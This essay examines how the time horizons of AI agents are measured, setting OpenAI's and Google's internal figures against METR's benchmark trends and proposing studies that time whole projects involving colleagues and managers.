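The bias can also go the other way, because people tend to delegate what they expect to work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research and found that high-level planning was rare. Researchers still do most of that planning themselves, so an agent that couldn't plan a research programme would have a measured success rate hardly lower than one that could.

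Researchers often run several agents at once, which probably affects how they divide the work. According to the Russian report, agents worked a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5. By the middle of that month, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Someone running 16 agents has a reason to look for pieces of a project that don't depend on each other, which would make the tasks shorter and more self-contained than the project as a whole.

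A delegated task is often partly self-contained, because the researcher has usually worked out what needs doing and put some of the context into the instructions. OpenAI describes its system as an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks under human direction.

People also step in while the agent is working. *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian article on OpenAI's September figures, reports that agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI has since changed its method, and its November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. Even then, someone has to check whether the agent succeeded, and TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

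An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff, in separate questions, how much headcount and how much computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of computing power. But usefulness may not grow in proportion to the time horizon. Kwa points out that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer.

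### Google's chart and a gap of thirty times

Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads that chart as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI he gets 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

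Naam compares these figures with what METR's method would predict for models of similar ability. The predictions are about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and about six hours, or 41 times Google's. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in real work.

The gap is probably real, but its size depends on several assumptions. The six- and nine-hour figures are estimates from a rule of thumb, not METR measurements. The rule links the 80% horizon to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index, so a five-point error would halve or double the gap.

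The hours may not be comparable either. METR times skilled newcomers, while an estimate made inside a company may assume a researcher who knows the code. Naam mentions an estimate that experts could be up to ten times faster than METR's baseliners. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave about a threefold gap at OpenAI and a fourfold gap at Google. Results at an 80% success rate are also very sensitive to impossible jobs and unclear instructions.

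### METR's suite of November 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues presented a longer, more open-ended suite that tests public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as the long-run trend in METR's 2025 paper. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, up from a little over threefold at the old pace.

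The lengths of METR's new long tasks are estimates, as are those of most long tasks in the earlier suite. In Kwa's note, his colleague Tom Cunningham warns that a shared error in such estimates could distort the recent trend. If the longest tasks were half as long as METR thinks, and this had begun to affect the results only in the past year, one of that year's 3.3 doublings would come from that error, and the true doubling time would be about five months.

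METR also tested judgment, and the models did worse on those tests. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The summary's account of the first test is a little confusing. It reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Perhaps a design can clear the bar without being good enough to use. Either way, the models have improved, since METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

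These tests address Lee's point that people judge much real work by opinion, but not his point about colleagues, because one worker can design an evaluation or assess an argument alone. The results suggest that automatic scoring hides a weakness, but they don't show how much harder it would be to work with a team or a changing goal. They also don't yet show a trend, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

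### Whether the gap is constant

Supporters of self-contained tasks can reply that these tasks allow a fair comparison between people and models. If METR timed employees with five years' experience of a project and then gave the same job to a model that had never seen it, the result would mostly measure the model's lack of experience. METR instead gives people and models the same materials, so the difference in their results has more to do with ability. An evaluator can also repeat a self-contained task with every new model, which is hardly possible with a real project whose staff and goals have changed.

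They argue more convincingly that the trend can be right even if the level is wrong. Suppose agents' horizons on real work are always one seventeenth of their horizons on METR's tasks, which is roughly the gap between a 40-hour week and the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures. Both horizons would then double equally fast, and the horizon on real work would lag by about four doublings, or 15 months at METR's latest pace. Even a hundredfold gap, as Naam acknowledges, is only about seven doublings.

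Kwa defends the method on the grounds that the most important results of the 2025 paper were the speed of the trend and the date at which it would reach a month of work, not the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this distinction between the trend and individual horizons. A shared error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short but would barely change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger baseliners on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

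This helps only if the gap stays the same. The messiness analysis suggests it does, at least for fairly tidy tasks and models up to early 2025. Naam argues it is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures also took about five months to double, compared with 3.6 months for METR's. But if OpenAI's researchers were handing over harder jobs as the agents improved, these figures would understate the progress. A growing gap is therefore plausible but unproven.

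The disagreement will soon matter more. Kwa recalls that the long-run trend in the 2025 paper reached a one-month horizon (167 working hours, by METR's count) in 2030. If models have reached a one-week horizon and it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach one month around the middle of 2027. Few month-long jobs are self-contained, so a one-month horizon will be harder to interpret than a one-hour horizon was.

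### Timing projects that involve other people

A simple first step would be to put the two sets of hours on the same scale. OpenAI or Google could use its own method to estimate the lengths of some METR tasks that people have already completed, without seeing the recorded times. If the estimates were about a tenth of METR's figures, much of Naam's gap would come from how the hours were measured. The company could also pick some jobs at random before giving them to an agent and have an employee do them by hand. The employee's times would check the estimates, and comparing them from month to month would show whether researchers were delegating harder work.

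To find out what context and colleagues add, evaluators would need to time whole projects. They could prepare two versions of one project. The first would give the worker complete instructions and a fixed goal. In the second, some of the information would be available only from colleagues, a manager would give feedback, and the goal would change once at a planned point. Different people and different agents would do each version, and reviewers would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. If the second version took people twice as long, agents should find it harder for that reason alone, so evaluators would need to compare agents' performance on it with their performance on self-contained tasks of the same length.

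Evaluators would also have to limit how much time the manager spends giving feedback. An agent that gets two hours of feedback a week may do much better than one that gets ten minutes, and the people it is compared with should get the same amount. Evaluators could then report a horizon for each amount of feedback, which would give Kwa's three-year horizon a definite meaning.

Such a study would be expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs to do it. At that rate, timing three people on each of the two versions of ten projects would cost at least $480,000, not counting managers, colleagues, reviewers and failed attempts.

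A company could avoid part of the cost by taking projects it needs done anyway and randomly assigning some to employees working without agents and others to agents with the same manager. Each project would be done only once, because nobody will pay to have the same month-long project done six times. The company would need dozens of projects because they differ so much. It would also have to repeat the study with later models to see whether the gap is growing, since a single comparison can only show its size.
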